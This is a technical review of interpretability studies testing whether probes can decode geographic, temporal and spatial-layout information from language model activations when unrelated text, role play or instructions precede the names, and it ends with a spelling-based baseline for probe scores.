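The length of the added text does not seem to cause the drop. "What is the latitude and longitude of" is about as long as ten random tokens, and it had almost no effect. Gurnee and Tegmark do not explain the drop. There are at least three plausible explanations, and more than one could be true.

Random tokens may disrupt how the model assembles the name. Barenholtz points out that the stored vector at the name token belongs only to the name's last fragment, so for most names attention has to collect the rest from earlier tokens. In "rit maple kg so Cairo", nothing marks where the name begins, so attention may also collect some of the noise. The drop from capitals makes this more plausible, because it suggests that the scores are sensitive to problems in assembling a name. If assembly is the main cause, scores should drop less for single-token names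 than for long ones, and a line break before the name should reduce the drop.

Another explanation is that the input is unlike almost anything in the training text. Where strings of unrelated fragments do occur, as in corrupted files, facts about Cairo seldom help predict the next words. By the argument from training, the model would then be unlikely to learn to prepare those facts. If this explanation is right, the damage comes from incoherence, and an ordinary sentence about an unrelated topic should do much less harm.

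The loss may also come from the fact that every name had different random tokens. Suppose that the best weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the true latitude plus an error that is unrelated to latitude. If the latitudes have variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors have variance $\tau^2$, the best possible score is

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

A score of 0.9 means that $\tau^2$ is one ninth of $\sigma^2$. If text before the names doubles the error variance, the score falls to 0.82, and if it quadruples it, the score falls to 0.69. Text that shifts every activation by the same amount does not change $\tau^2$, because a refitted probe subtracts the shift. Random tokens drawn separately for each name shift each activation differently, so no single correction removes all the shifts.

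An activation has thousands of entries, so a refitted probe can avoid some of this noise by giving less weight to the entries most affected. That works well if the noise lies along a few directions and badly if it spreads over many. Ten tokens chosen at random from the whole vocabulary could push the activation in a great many directions, whereas the request for coordinates was identical for every name. The two prompts therefore differ in three ways: how coherent they are, how relevant they are to geography and whether they vary from name to name.

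Other prompts could distinguish between the explanations. The next table shows what each explanation predicts for a refitted probe that reads the name token.

| Text before the name | Disrupted assembly | Unnatural input | Noise that differs between names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten random tokens for every name | Clear loss | Clear loss | Little loss |
| Different random tokens for each name, then a line break | Smaller loss | Clear loss | Clear loss |
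| A different ordinary sentence for each name | Little loss | Little loss | Clear loss |
| The same letter-counting instruction for every name | Little loss | Little loss | Little loss |

None of the explanations predicts a large loss from a fixed letter-counting instruction, so the random-token result is only weak evidence against persistence under an unrelated task. If such an instruction did cause a large loss, the task itself would probably be the cause, with the model suppressing unneeded facts that interfere with needed ones, as the training argument allows.

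In ordinary use, the text before a name is rarely the same twice. One conversation might mention Cairo after a paragraph about spelling, and another after a recipe. The condition that puts a different sentence before each name comes closest to this. A probe could score well when every name follows the same instruction and still do badly in this condition, even if the model retrieved each city's location equally well in both.

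### Work on newer models

A brief search found no later study that tests whether a probe can still recover locations or dates from a newer model when unrelated tasks come before the names of places or people. Barenholtz used only bare names in his replication and says his claims do not concern the prompting results. The other recent studies of space and time in language models probe something else or give the model a different kind of task.

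Feuerstein and colleagues use embedding models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They choose pairs of early and late texts, add up the differences between their vectors to form a time axis, and rank other texts along it. The method recovers a meaningful chronological order for a set of State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. The researchers also vary which texts define the axis, including a control with randomly chosen texts in no particular order. But because each vector represents a whole speech, the method can't test whether the date associated with a single name is still encoded when the words before it change.

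Chu and colleagues asked models to describe a location, so the task itself required the models to use location. The models also learned most of the relevant geography from the study's additional training. Before that training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B described places in Los Angeles and London less accurately than a baseline that picked a training description at random, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better than the baseline. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the geography a model learns in ordinary pretraining persists under other tasks.

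Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) do vary the question in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*. They asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters about the direction between two British electoral wards (for example, whether Prescot is west of Todmorden), the distance between them, or whether one borders or lies within the other. Linear probes for these relations generalized fairly well to other wordings and regions in most models, though not in the Mistral family. However, all the questions are about geography, and the probes predict the kind of relation in the question. A test of persistence would need probes that predict where each ward lies.

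*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence about tasks that don't need a location, though it examines what models write and does not probe their activations. The study pairs 52 creative-writing prompts and 100 open-ended queries, none of which depends on where the user is, with each of the 193 countries recognized by the United Nations. It compares the answers with a baseline that mentions no location. In some conditions the country appears in a short profile before the user's request, and in others it appears in the system prompt, the standing instruction a chat model receives before a conversation.

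Models sometimes brought the country into their answers when the request gave no reason to. Information about place can therefore carry from the beginning of a prompt into an unrelated answer, which is further than it needs to go to be present at the name token. One system prompt includes the instruction to "avoid being generic", which could encourage local detail, but models also brought in the country when it appeared only in the profile. The information that carries over may not include geographic knowledge, because a model can set a story in Kenya by copying the country's name from the prompt, without using any information about where Kenya is.

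## Prompts that contradict a date or tell the model to ignore a topic

Unlike random tokens, coherent text can contradict a date the model has stored, often through role play. If a user asks a model to play Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, and then asks for the 41st US president, the model has stored an answer that its character could not have known. Bai and colleagues call such a clash concept incongruence. They tested how it affects a model's answers and the dates a probe can read.

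They had four chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993. The models answered questions about US presidents, identified either by number or by a year within 30 years of the character's death. Without a role, every model answered every question correctly. In character, accuracy on the questions they answered fell to about 92% for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano, and dropped very slightly for Claude.

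The models seldom declined to answer, even about events after the character's death. Llama declined 18.7% of the time and Claude 9.6%, and when Llama declined, it often gave the answer anyway. One model playing Marie Curie said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then added that her husband had told her it was Joe Biden. Accuracy also fell when the models played six living celebrities, so the character's death can't be the only cause of the drop.

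### Probing dates during role play

Bai and colleagues suspected that role play changes how a model represents time, and tested this with ridge regression probes on Llama and Gemma. The probes predicted the year asked for in 277 questions about presidents' terms, such as the second year of the 16th president's term. In the role-play condition, each question followed an instruction to play a character. The test questions and characters were not in the training set.

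They repeated the test on Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books, asking for release dates between 1950 and 2020. The table shows each result without role play and then with it. Error is measured as root mean square error, which reflects the typical miss but gives extra weight to large ones.

| Model and subject | Rank correlation | Probe error in years | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
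| Llama, presidents | 0.996 to 0.974 | 2.6 to 10.8 | 100% to 92% |
| Gemma, presidents | 0.998 to 0.994 | 2.2 to 5.4 | 100% to 92% |
| Llama, artworks | 0.87 to 0.85 | 7.3 to 7.7 | 85.0% to 38.6% |
| Gemma, artworks | 0.84 to 0.81 | 8.2 to 8.9 | 93.0% to 81.8% |

The accuracy column comes from different questions than the probe columns. For presidents, the models had to name the person in office. For artworks, they answered 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a work came out in a given year.

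The probe's questions all ask for a date, so the task is related to the probed quantity and only the role works against it. The plotted results come from the last layer at the last token, where the model prepares the first word of its reply. A character may open a reply differently from a plain assistant, which could make dates harder to read at that token even if they were unchanged at earlier ones.

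Role play also weakened the model's information about whether the character had died. After "You are" and a name, a probe on Llama told dead people from living ones with about 85% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% after "Tell me something about" and the name. The model still encoded some of this information during role play, since the set contained equal numbers of dead and living people and guessing would score only 50%. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the model skips this information when playing a role is therefore too strong. The comparison prompt also asks for facts about the person, so some of the gap may come from that request.

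### An offset or scattered errors

Bai and colleagues interpret the high rank correlations and larger errors as a sign that role play adds an offset to the model's timeline but largely preserves the order of events. The order clearly survived, but they appear to have refitted their probes for role play. Refitting would have removed a constant offset, so the extra error must come from something that varies between prompts.

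The high correlation doesn't favor an offset over random scatter either, because the presidents' terms cover more than two centuries. Years spread evenly from 1789 to 2025 have a standard deviation of about 68 years. If role play left Llama's probe with purely random errors of 10.8 years, the correlation between true and predicted years would still be

$$\frac{68}{\sqrt{68^2 + 10.8^2}} \approx 0.99$$

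The rank correlation would be almost the same if the years were evenly spread. The measured value of 0.974 is slightly lower, so scatter is enough to explain the result.

Each character could still shift dates by a different amount. Playing Mark Twain, who died in 1910, might pull dates further back than playing Bob Marley, who died in 1981. The probe couldn't correct for the shifts of characters outside its training set, and in the pooled results these shifts would look like scatter. The average signed error for each character would reveal them.

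A similar problem affects the claim that Llama encodes relative rather than absolute time. Bai and colleagues base it partly on rank correlations within five-year windows of artwork dates, which ranged from −0.11 to 0.31 without role play. But a probe with an error of 7.3 years can't order works released so close together much better than that. Five consecutive years have a standard deviation of 1.4 years, for which the same formula gives a correlation of 0.19. The 14 measured values average 0.18, about what a noisy estimate of the absolute date would produce.

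### Whether the shifts explain the wrong answers

For artworks, the probe's error rose by only 0.4 years for Llama and 0.7 for Gemma. These differences understate the disturbance. If role play adds errors that are independent of the existing ones, the squared errors add up, so the added error for Llama is

$$\sqrt{7.7^2 - 7.3^2} \approx 2.4 \text{ years}$$

The same calculation gives 3.5 years for Gemma. Both increases in error are still small, and the larger increase didn't go with the larger drop in accuracy. Llama had the smaller increase but lost 46 percentage points of accuracy, while Gemma lost 11. On presidents, Llama's probe error rose by 8.2 years and Gemma's by 3.2, yet both lost about 8 points.

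Llama answered 85% of the artwork questions correctly without a role, even though the probe's error was already 7.3 years. Unless the false years in the questions were far from the true ones, the model must have used more precise information than the probe recovered. A slight increase in the probe's error is therefore unlikely to explain why Llama lost more than half of its correct answers.

Its accuracy of 38.6% suggests another explanation. If "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, guessing would score 50%, so a lower score would mean the model tended to give the wrong answer. A model playing someone who died in 1950 might deny that a film came out in 1977 because the character could not have seen it, even if the model's stored date for the film is intact.

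Some evidence supports the link that Bai and colleagues propose. They tried a stricter prompt, which gave the character's year of death and told the model to know nothing of later events. The artwork error rose to 8.2 years for Llama and 9.3 for Gemma, and accuracy fell by a further 6.5 and 8.1 points. These results show that the dates and the answers tend to worsen together, but they don't show that one causes the other, because a stricter role could damage each separately.

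### Instructions to think about a word or not

A prompt can also tell a model to ignore a topic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests such instructions on Anthropic's Claude models. Each prompt asked the model to write out a given sentence and, while writing, either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it.

The test measures how closely the activations match a concept vector, a direction associated with the word. In a later replication, the researchers built this vector from the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about aquariums", minus the average of such activations for other words. They then computed the cosine similarity between the vector $v$ and the activation $a$ at each token of the sentence:

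$$\cos(a, v) = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Concept vectors for unrelated words provide a baseline.

All the Claude models had above-baseline similarity when told to think about the word. Similarity was lower when they were told not to, but for most models it stayed above the baseline. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. It was much smaller, or absent, when the prompt only mentioned the word, as in "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The direct instruction therefore had an effect beyond that of positive or negative wording.

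In 2026, researchers repeated the test on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Every model represented the word more strongly than the baseline when told to think about it. When the models were told not to, the representation was near the baseline but often slightly above it. The researchers also told the models that the word was "irrelevant to this task", which is closer to an instruction to ignore a topic. Neither this nor a more forceful "do not think about" gave more control than the original prompts.

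*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a simple mechanism. Attention carries some information about any earlier word forward to later tokens. An instruction to think about a word may mark it as worth attending to, so that more of this information moves forward, and an instruction not to think about it may do the opposite. The replication paper favors this explanation over the idea that models monitor their own states, because models with under a billion parameters show the effect and its strength has no clear trend with model size. The paper did not trace the attention heads involved, so the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

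In newer Claude models, the similarity falls back to the baseline by the final layer. The concept may still be present, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole activation and so drops when other components grow. An activation with a component of 3 along the concept vector and 4 at right angles to it has a similarity of 0.6. If the other component grows to 7, the similarity drops to 0.39, although the component along the concept vector is still 3. Information about the next token may outweigh the concept like this. In the open models, confidence in the next token usually rose before the concept faded, but the timing of the two was only weakly related across words.

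These experiments concern words that appear in the prompt, but Cairo's latitude has to come from the model's weights. Attention could carry "aquariums" forward without retrieving any facts about aquariums. If the MLPs add location at the name token, as Geva and colleagues' account of recall implies, an instruction to ignore geography might have little effect there and more at later tokens. Mentioning geography, even to exclude it, could also slightly strengthen the model's representation of it. Detecting this requires a third prompt that doesn't mention geography.

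Similarity to a concept vector measures how strongly a topic is present, while a latitude probe has to recover a different value for each city. A refitted probe can correct for a uniformly weaker signal if the noise is small, so a concept can weaken without an equal drop in how well a probe decodes a coordinate.

### Probes for truth in changing contexts

A stronger disturbance could change what a frozen probe measures. The best evidence comes from probes that predict whether a statement is true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained several such probes on versions of Llama-2 and OLMo, then placed another statement before the one being tested. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" makes it more likely that "The children are wet" is true, while a statement from another example should make no difference.

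In Llama-2-7B, for probes trained without any preceding statement, unrelated statements changed the predicted probability of truth about 0.8 to 1.2 times as much as relevant statements did, depending on the probe and dataset. Random characters changed it about 0.7 to 1.0 times as much. For probes trained on examples that included relevant preceding statements, these ratios fell to about 0.6 to 0.8 for unrelated statements and 0.4 to 0.6 for random characters.

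A frozen latitude probe trained only on bare names might drift in the same way after unrelated text, and more varied training prompts might reduce this drift. However, a change that is large for a probability of truth could be small compared with the range of latitudes on a world map.

Schouten and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo. In the later layers of the tuned model, the probe's output depended more on whether the text called the preceding statement correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with its own assessment. A prompt that says Cairo is in Norway might therefore affect a chat model more than a base model.

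In the opposite-day experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, Gemma's answers reversed along with the frozen probe's readings. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. During a role play about spiritual energy, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about that topic but was still 95.0% on general questions.

Other conversations suggest that the readings follow the model's current role. In one, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues consider this more consistent with role play than with a change in the model's knowledge. In the conversation about spiritual energy, they added an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers, and the readings partly recovered.

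Openly fictional text had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the readings. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one under test changed them more, but still far less than the role-play conversations did. Likewise, a story set in a Norwegian Cairo might leave the latitude reading close to the city's real latitude, while a conversation in which the model itself has described that Cairo might move the reading further away. This is a guess, because the experiments tested yes-or-no answers and latitude is a continuous quantity.

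### Lost dates, changed codes and fictional facts

A frozen probe can fail because the model has lost information about a date, encodes it differently or represents what is true within the fiction. Bai and colleagues found higher errors, which suggest a partial loss, since a refitted probe can adapt to a new linear code. Lampinen and colleagues found reversed readings, which need not involve any loss, because true and false answers remained distinguishable.

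A model can also represent real and fictional facts at the same time. According to Schouten and colleagues, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories in which a character's belief might be mistaken, and linear probes could accurately decode both the character's belief and the true state of affairs. Similarly, a model might represent both Cairo's real latitude and its fictional one at the same token, so a probe could decode the fictional latitude even if the real one were still there.

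The artwork questions could help separate these cases, because many of the works came out before the character's death and many after it. If accuracy fell only for the later works while a refitted probe still recovered their dates, the model would probably be following the fiction. If the refitted probe's error rose equally for earlier and later works, role play would be making date information less precise in general. If the model had changed how it encodes dates, the frozen probe would fail on works whose dates the refitted probe could still recover.

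## Spatial layouts described in the prompt

A language model can learn that "the cup is left of the book" only from the prompt, unlike the location of Cairo, which it can recall from training. Researchers have tested how models handle layouts given only in the prompt, using objects in a room, containers in a row and words on a hidden grid.

When the task doesn't need spatial information, there is less reason to expect a model to represent a layout described in the prompt than the location of a well-known place. Early MLPs can add stored facts about Cairo whenever the name appears, but the position of a cup described in the prompt isn't stored in the weights. The model has to compute it from the description, and this can happen later, when the position is needed, because every later token can attend to the description. Computing every spatial relation in advance would also take up a lot of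 room in the activations. Five objects have 10 pairwise relations and 20 objects have 190, while a later question usually concerns only one or two.

In most of the experiments below, the question comes after the description, so it can't affect the activations at the description's words. Any effect of the question has to be measured at later tokens.

### A single stated relation

The easiest case is a relation that the prompt states outright. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct short sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. They read the residual stream at the last token before the full stop. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly and matched nonlinear probes. But "above" appears in the sentence just two tokens before the one they read,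 so a probe could succeed just because attention had carried that word forward.

Their test of geometry is stricter. If the model encodes space, its direction for "above and right" should be close to the sum of its directions for "above" and "right". At layer 24, the angle between the diagonal direction and the sum averaged 67 degrees over four diagonal relations. It fell to 6 degrees when the researchers kept only the few dimensions that best captured the differences between relations. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so 67 degrees is evidence of some structure, but at that angle the sum accounts for only about 16% of the diagonal direction's squared length.

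Tehenan and colleagues also added the direction for a spatial relation, such as "above", to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3% of 600 cases. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". This is weak evidence that the model uses an internal map, because adding the direction for "above" may simply make that word more likely. Every prompt stayed on the subject of position.

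### Layouts that the model has to work out

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* uses harder problems that require combining several statements. The researchers wrote 2,000 training problems and 200 test problems for each of three tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic. The model had to answer each four-option question with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The table gives the range of results across the three languages, with the $R^2$ of the best layer.

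| Task | Example | Quantity predicted | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $R^2$ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, $R^2$ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | B is left of A, C is behind B. Where is C relative to A? | Position of the last object relative to the first | 0.25 to 0.38 | 0.24 to 0.37 | 31% to 49% |
| Orientation | You face north, turn right, turn around. Which way do you face? | Final heading | About 0 | About 0 | 26% to 28% |
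| Program execution | Start at (0, 0, 0), move right by 2, reflect, move up by 1 | Final coordinates | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 53% to 62% |

These scores are low. At the highest, 0.457, the typical error is still 74% of the standard deviation of the true coordinates.

Some of the reported numbers also conflict. For program execution in English, Qwen's peak is about 0.25 near layer 16 in the text but 0.402 at layer 20 in the results table. A figure caption and the discussion also give 0.40, so the lower number is probably a mistake. The table lists layer 31 as the best layer for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28 layers, so those rows must contain the wrong layer or the wrong model. In two of the three models, the program-execution results for Chinese and Arabic are identical to the last digit. Small differences between languages or models in this study therefore deserve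 little weight.

Llama scored between 0% and 4% on every task, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to answer in the expected format. Comparing its accuracy with its probe scores, which were about as high as Qwen's, is therefore uninformative. The single-letter format also lowers small models' accuracy. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Gemini-2.5-Flash reaches 80% to 86% on small mazes when it can reason in writing.

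A simple feature of the text might explain the scores for relations. Each problem has $S$ statements, between 3 and 10, and each statement places a new object next to an earlier one. Only $D$ of the statements lie on the path from the first object to the last, and these determine the answer. Suppose a probe could read nothing but a tally of the whole prompt, such as the number of times "right" appears minus the number of times "left" does. If the problem generator picks objects and relations uniformly at random, this tally explains the following share of the variance in the true left-right position, where the bars stand for averages:

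$$R^2 = \frac{\bar{D}}{\bar{S}}$$

$S$ averages 6.5, and $D$ averages between 2.5 and 2.8, depending on how the generator keeps the last object from being placed directly next to the first. The tally alone would therefore score between 0.38 and 0.42, which is about as high as the best probe in the study or higher. The probes may have picked up only a count of direction words, rather than the layout.

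### Transient and fragmented representations

The study concludes that models' spatial representations are transient and fragmented across tasks. "Transient" here refers to change from layer to layer. In the two instruction-tuned models, probe scores for relations and program execution peak roughly 70% to 80% of the way through the layers, then drop sharply. At the answer position, the last layers have to turn a location into one of four letters, so a drop there would be normal even in a model that used the location well. The drop isn't evidence that the model would lose the layout if the next sentence changed the subject.

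The evidence for fragmentation comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set (114,688 for Qwen). Between 3% and 5% of the features responded to spatial properties, and the overlap between tasks was only 12% to 18%. However, the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each task. Two autoencoders can divide the same information into different features even when trained on the same data, so the overlap needs a baseline, such as the overlap between two autoencoders trained on one task.

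A more direct test would train a probe on one task and apply it unchanged to another. The relations and program execution tasks would suit this because both involve positions along the same three axes. The study trains and tests its probes within each task and does not report testing them across tasks. The low overlap could mean that each task has its own code, or that the tasks share a code that the autoencoders split up differently.

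Two interventions on Qwen tested whether the model uses the information the probes decoded. For program execution, the researchers reversed one operation in the prompt, such as changing a move left to a move right, and copied activations from that run into the original run. The answers shifted towards the altered program's result, most strongly for copies at layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all at the final layers. Copying the last token's activation at the final layer would have reproduced the altered answer exactly, since no layers follow. The small effect there suggests that the copies covered only earlier tokens, whose information had already passed to later tokens. The copies also carried over everything else that differed between the two prompts, including the changed word itself, so they don't isolate a representation of position.

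The other intervention removed the most important spatial features. Accuracy fell by 14.5% on program execution and by 29% on orientation, while removing non-spatial features made almost no difference. The orientation result is doubtful because Qwen's best accuracy on that task was only 28%, and a relative fall of 29% would bring it to about 20%. Someone guessing on 200 questions would score between 19% and 31% about 95% of the time, so both values are consistent with guessing. The probes had also detected no trace of the heading.

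### Parts of a layout that the goal does not need

In all the problems above, the probe predicts the quantity that the question is about. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) separates what is probed from what is asked by probing for facts with different roles in a planning task. The prompt describes a row of named containers and their contents, such as a bucket with a car and a key in it, followed by a desired arrangement. The model has to list the moves that turn the first arrangement into the second. It can step left or right, pick up an object in the container beside it, or put one down.

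The next move depends only on which object to handle next and its direction from the agent. Judging how moves affect later progress requires a little more information, including the agent's position, what it holds and what is in the nearby container. A general map would also include the contents of every container. The name of the container at each position matters even less, because moves are specified without names.

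Li and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on the activation from which the model produces its next move. They rescaled the probes' scores so that 0 matches a random baseline and 100 is perfect. They tested Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Pythia models, several before and after fine-tuning on the task. Llama-2-13B reached the desired arrangement in 3% of problems when given just a few examples, and in 88% after fine-tuning.

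In the fine-tuned models, the probes recovered most of the information about the next object and its direction, and also recovered where the agent stood and what it held. They could barely recover the full contents of the containers, and they scored only 15 to 20 on container names, except in the largest Phi-3 model, where they reached 43. Fine-tuning raised the scores for several goal-related facts by 40 to 70 points but changed those for container names and contents by less than 5. When a change to the task made a previously irrelevant fact affect the goal, the fine-tuned models encoded that fact too.

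The missing facts could still be recovered from activations elsewhere in the prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B's activations over all mentions of an object. A probe on these averages alone recovered which container held the object with a score of 96, and the same method recovered the position of each named container perfectly. Adding the activation used for the next move lowered the score for contents slightly, to 93. The next move does depend on whether an object is in the nearby container. For that fact, the averages alone scored 42, and adding the next-move activation raised the score to 92.

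The high scores at the mentions are unsurprising. In "Bucket A is occupied by a car", the container's name comes just before the object, so attention needs to carry it only a few tokens. But the contrast between tokens matches Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall. Because of this contrast, a researcher who probed only the answer position would wrongly conclude that the model had discarded most of the layout.

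The container names come closer to being irrelevant than any other spatial fact in these studies. But the prompt uses them to describe both the current and the desired arrangement, so the model has to match names to positions before it can plan. The model doesn't need the names only when it states a move.

### Layouts that models encode but hardly use

A layout can also go unused when the task does need it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned an arbitrary word to each cell of a hidden grid, or to each point on a hidden line. For the grids, the model received only a list of words produced by a random walk from cell to neighbouring cell. For the lines, it received pairs of neighbours. In three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, the activations gradually came to mirror the hidden layout as the list grew. The researchers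 measured this partly with the normalized Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours in the layout and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbours have similar activations.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if it doesn't. In their first experiment, the models reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbour when it formed the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the same kind of walk appeared in the user's message, which only delayed the response by a few formatting tokens. The layout was at least as clear in the activations when the walk was in the user's message, so poor encoding can't explain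 the failure.

The other experiment added a task that required the layout. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two cells below it, and then a new word to complete. All the open models did poorly. Their best score on any grid was about 40%, on the one with 16 cells. Picking any word seen next to the new word in the walk would score about 30% on the one-step version of the rule. On the two-step version, the six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, leaving three to guess from, which would score 33%. Most of the 40% could therefore come from shortcuts like these.

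The rule wasn't too hard, since some models scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word. Lepori and colleagues also found that when the text switched from the walk to the examples, the activations at the same words reflected the layout less faithfully, even though the new task depended on it. However, they measured this with Dirichlet energy, which compares whole activations and so can get worse when other information is added. A refitted probe might still have recovered the layout. They also inferred mainly from wrong answers that the layout was inert, and did not remove it to see whether the answers got worse.

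Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on lines but failed on grids. The models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, and newer models have since replaced all four.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) found that base versions of Qwen3 are more accurate when the prompt begins with solved problems. Each solved problem has its own walk and its own assignment of words, so the model can't copy the answer. With up to 32 solved problems, accuracy rose on all five layouts tested. Refitted probes separated neighbouring from non-neighbouring words equally well with and without the solved problems, so the improvement did not come from the model representing the layout more clearly.

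But a probe trained with solved problems in the prompt and then frozen failed when the researchers removed those problems, even though the final walk and question were the same. The layout must have moved at least partly to other directions in the activations. A constant offset, like the one that made every date 100 years late, can't explain the failure, because the probe uses only the distances between words, which don't change when all the words move by the same amount.

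Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that encoded the layout and, for comparison, random directions. The extra drop in the correct answer's probability from erasing the layout directions was larger with solved problems than without them, which suggests that the model used the layout more when given them. They describe this use as partial and note that shortcuts such as eliminating candidates also contributed to the higher accuracy.

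This is good evidence that earlier text can change how a model encodes a layout without making the layout less decodable. But the solved problems taught the model the task it faced next, which made the layout more relevant. Unrelated text before the walk, such as a page of arithmetic, could have a different effect.

### No test with an unrelated task

None of these experiments gives the model a layout and then an unrelated task. Tehenan and colleagues probe statements of position, and *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* compares three spatial tasks. Lepori and colleagues and Matsutani and colleagues each add a second task, but it depends on the layout. Li and colleagues come closest, because some of the facts they probe don't affect the next move, though the task is still about moving objects between containers.

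The prompt could be short: "The cup is left of the book. The book is left of the lamp. Give the length of the word cup." From the activations at the second "cup", the probe would predict the cup's position relative to the lamp, which neither sentence states. A control prompt would end with "Give the position of the cup" instead. The layouts should vary enough that the probe can't score well by counting direction words. If the probe could decode the position only in the control, the model would be working out the layout only when the task needs it, as we would expect from the results of Li and colleagues.

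## How much the name alone reveals

A place name hints at the place's location wherever it appears, whereas a cup's position can be known only from the sentences that describe it. Someone who has never heard of Krasnoyarsk or Stow-on-the-Wold can guess that the first is in Russia and the second is in England. A probe can learn the same hints from the names in its training data. Telling the model to count letters doesn't remove these hints, so the probe could still predict latitude fairly well even if the model had stopped retrieving facts about the place.

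A regression that counts the letter sequences in each name and ignores the rest of the prompt would always make the same prediction for Cairo. Its score would not change under any unrelated or adversarial prompt, even though it uses no language model. A regression of this kind scores 0.61 on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places.

Activations contain some of this information from the start. The residual stream begins as the token's stored vector, and Barenholtz found that a probe on these vectors alone explains about half of the variance in coordinates. Later layers add to this vector, so they could remove the information only by cancelling part of it. Training is unlikely to have produced this cancellation for questions about spelling, because answering them requires information about the token.

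### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best $R^2$ that anyone could reach from a chosen set of simple features, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could reach from the full input. If $T$ is the quantity to predict, $O$ the simple features and $I$ the full input, then

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

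$\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance of $T$ among cases with identical features, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over all cases. If the first three letters of a name determined the place's latitude exactly, no variance would remain and the floor for those letters would be 1, whereas if they were unrelated to latitude, the floor would be 0.

The gap between the ceiling and the floor is the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

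$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe gets a $U$ of 0 if it matches the simple features and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. Probes can also score below the floor, which makes $U$ negative.

For the places and dates, Garg counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name. "Cairo" has nine, including "Ca", "iro" and "airo". Garg then fitted ridge regression, a neural network and two versions of gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), chose the one that did best on names set aside from the training set, and scored it once on Gurnee and Tegmark's test names. Garg used the same strings that Llama-2 received, so the floor includes any information from "Iowa's" in "Iowa's Dallas County".

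Nobody can estimate the ceiling from these data, because locating an unfamiliar town takes knowledge that a list of other towns doesn't contain. Garg therefore sets the ceiling to 1, which can only make a positive $U$ too low. A better text-only readout might raise the floor, in which case the reported $U$ is too high. The values in the table are approximate for both reasons.

| Dataset | Floor from spelling (95% interval) | $U$, Llama-2-7B | $U$, Llama-2-70B |
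|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States places | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.21 | 0.54 |

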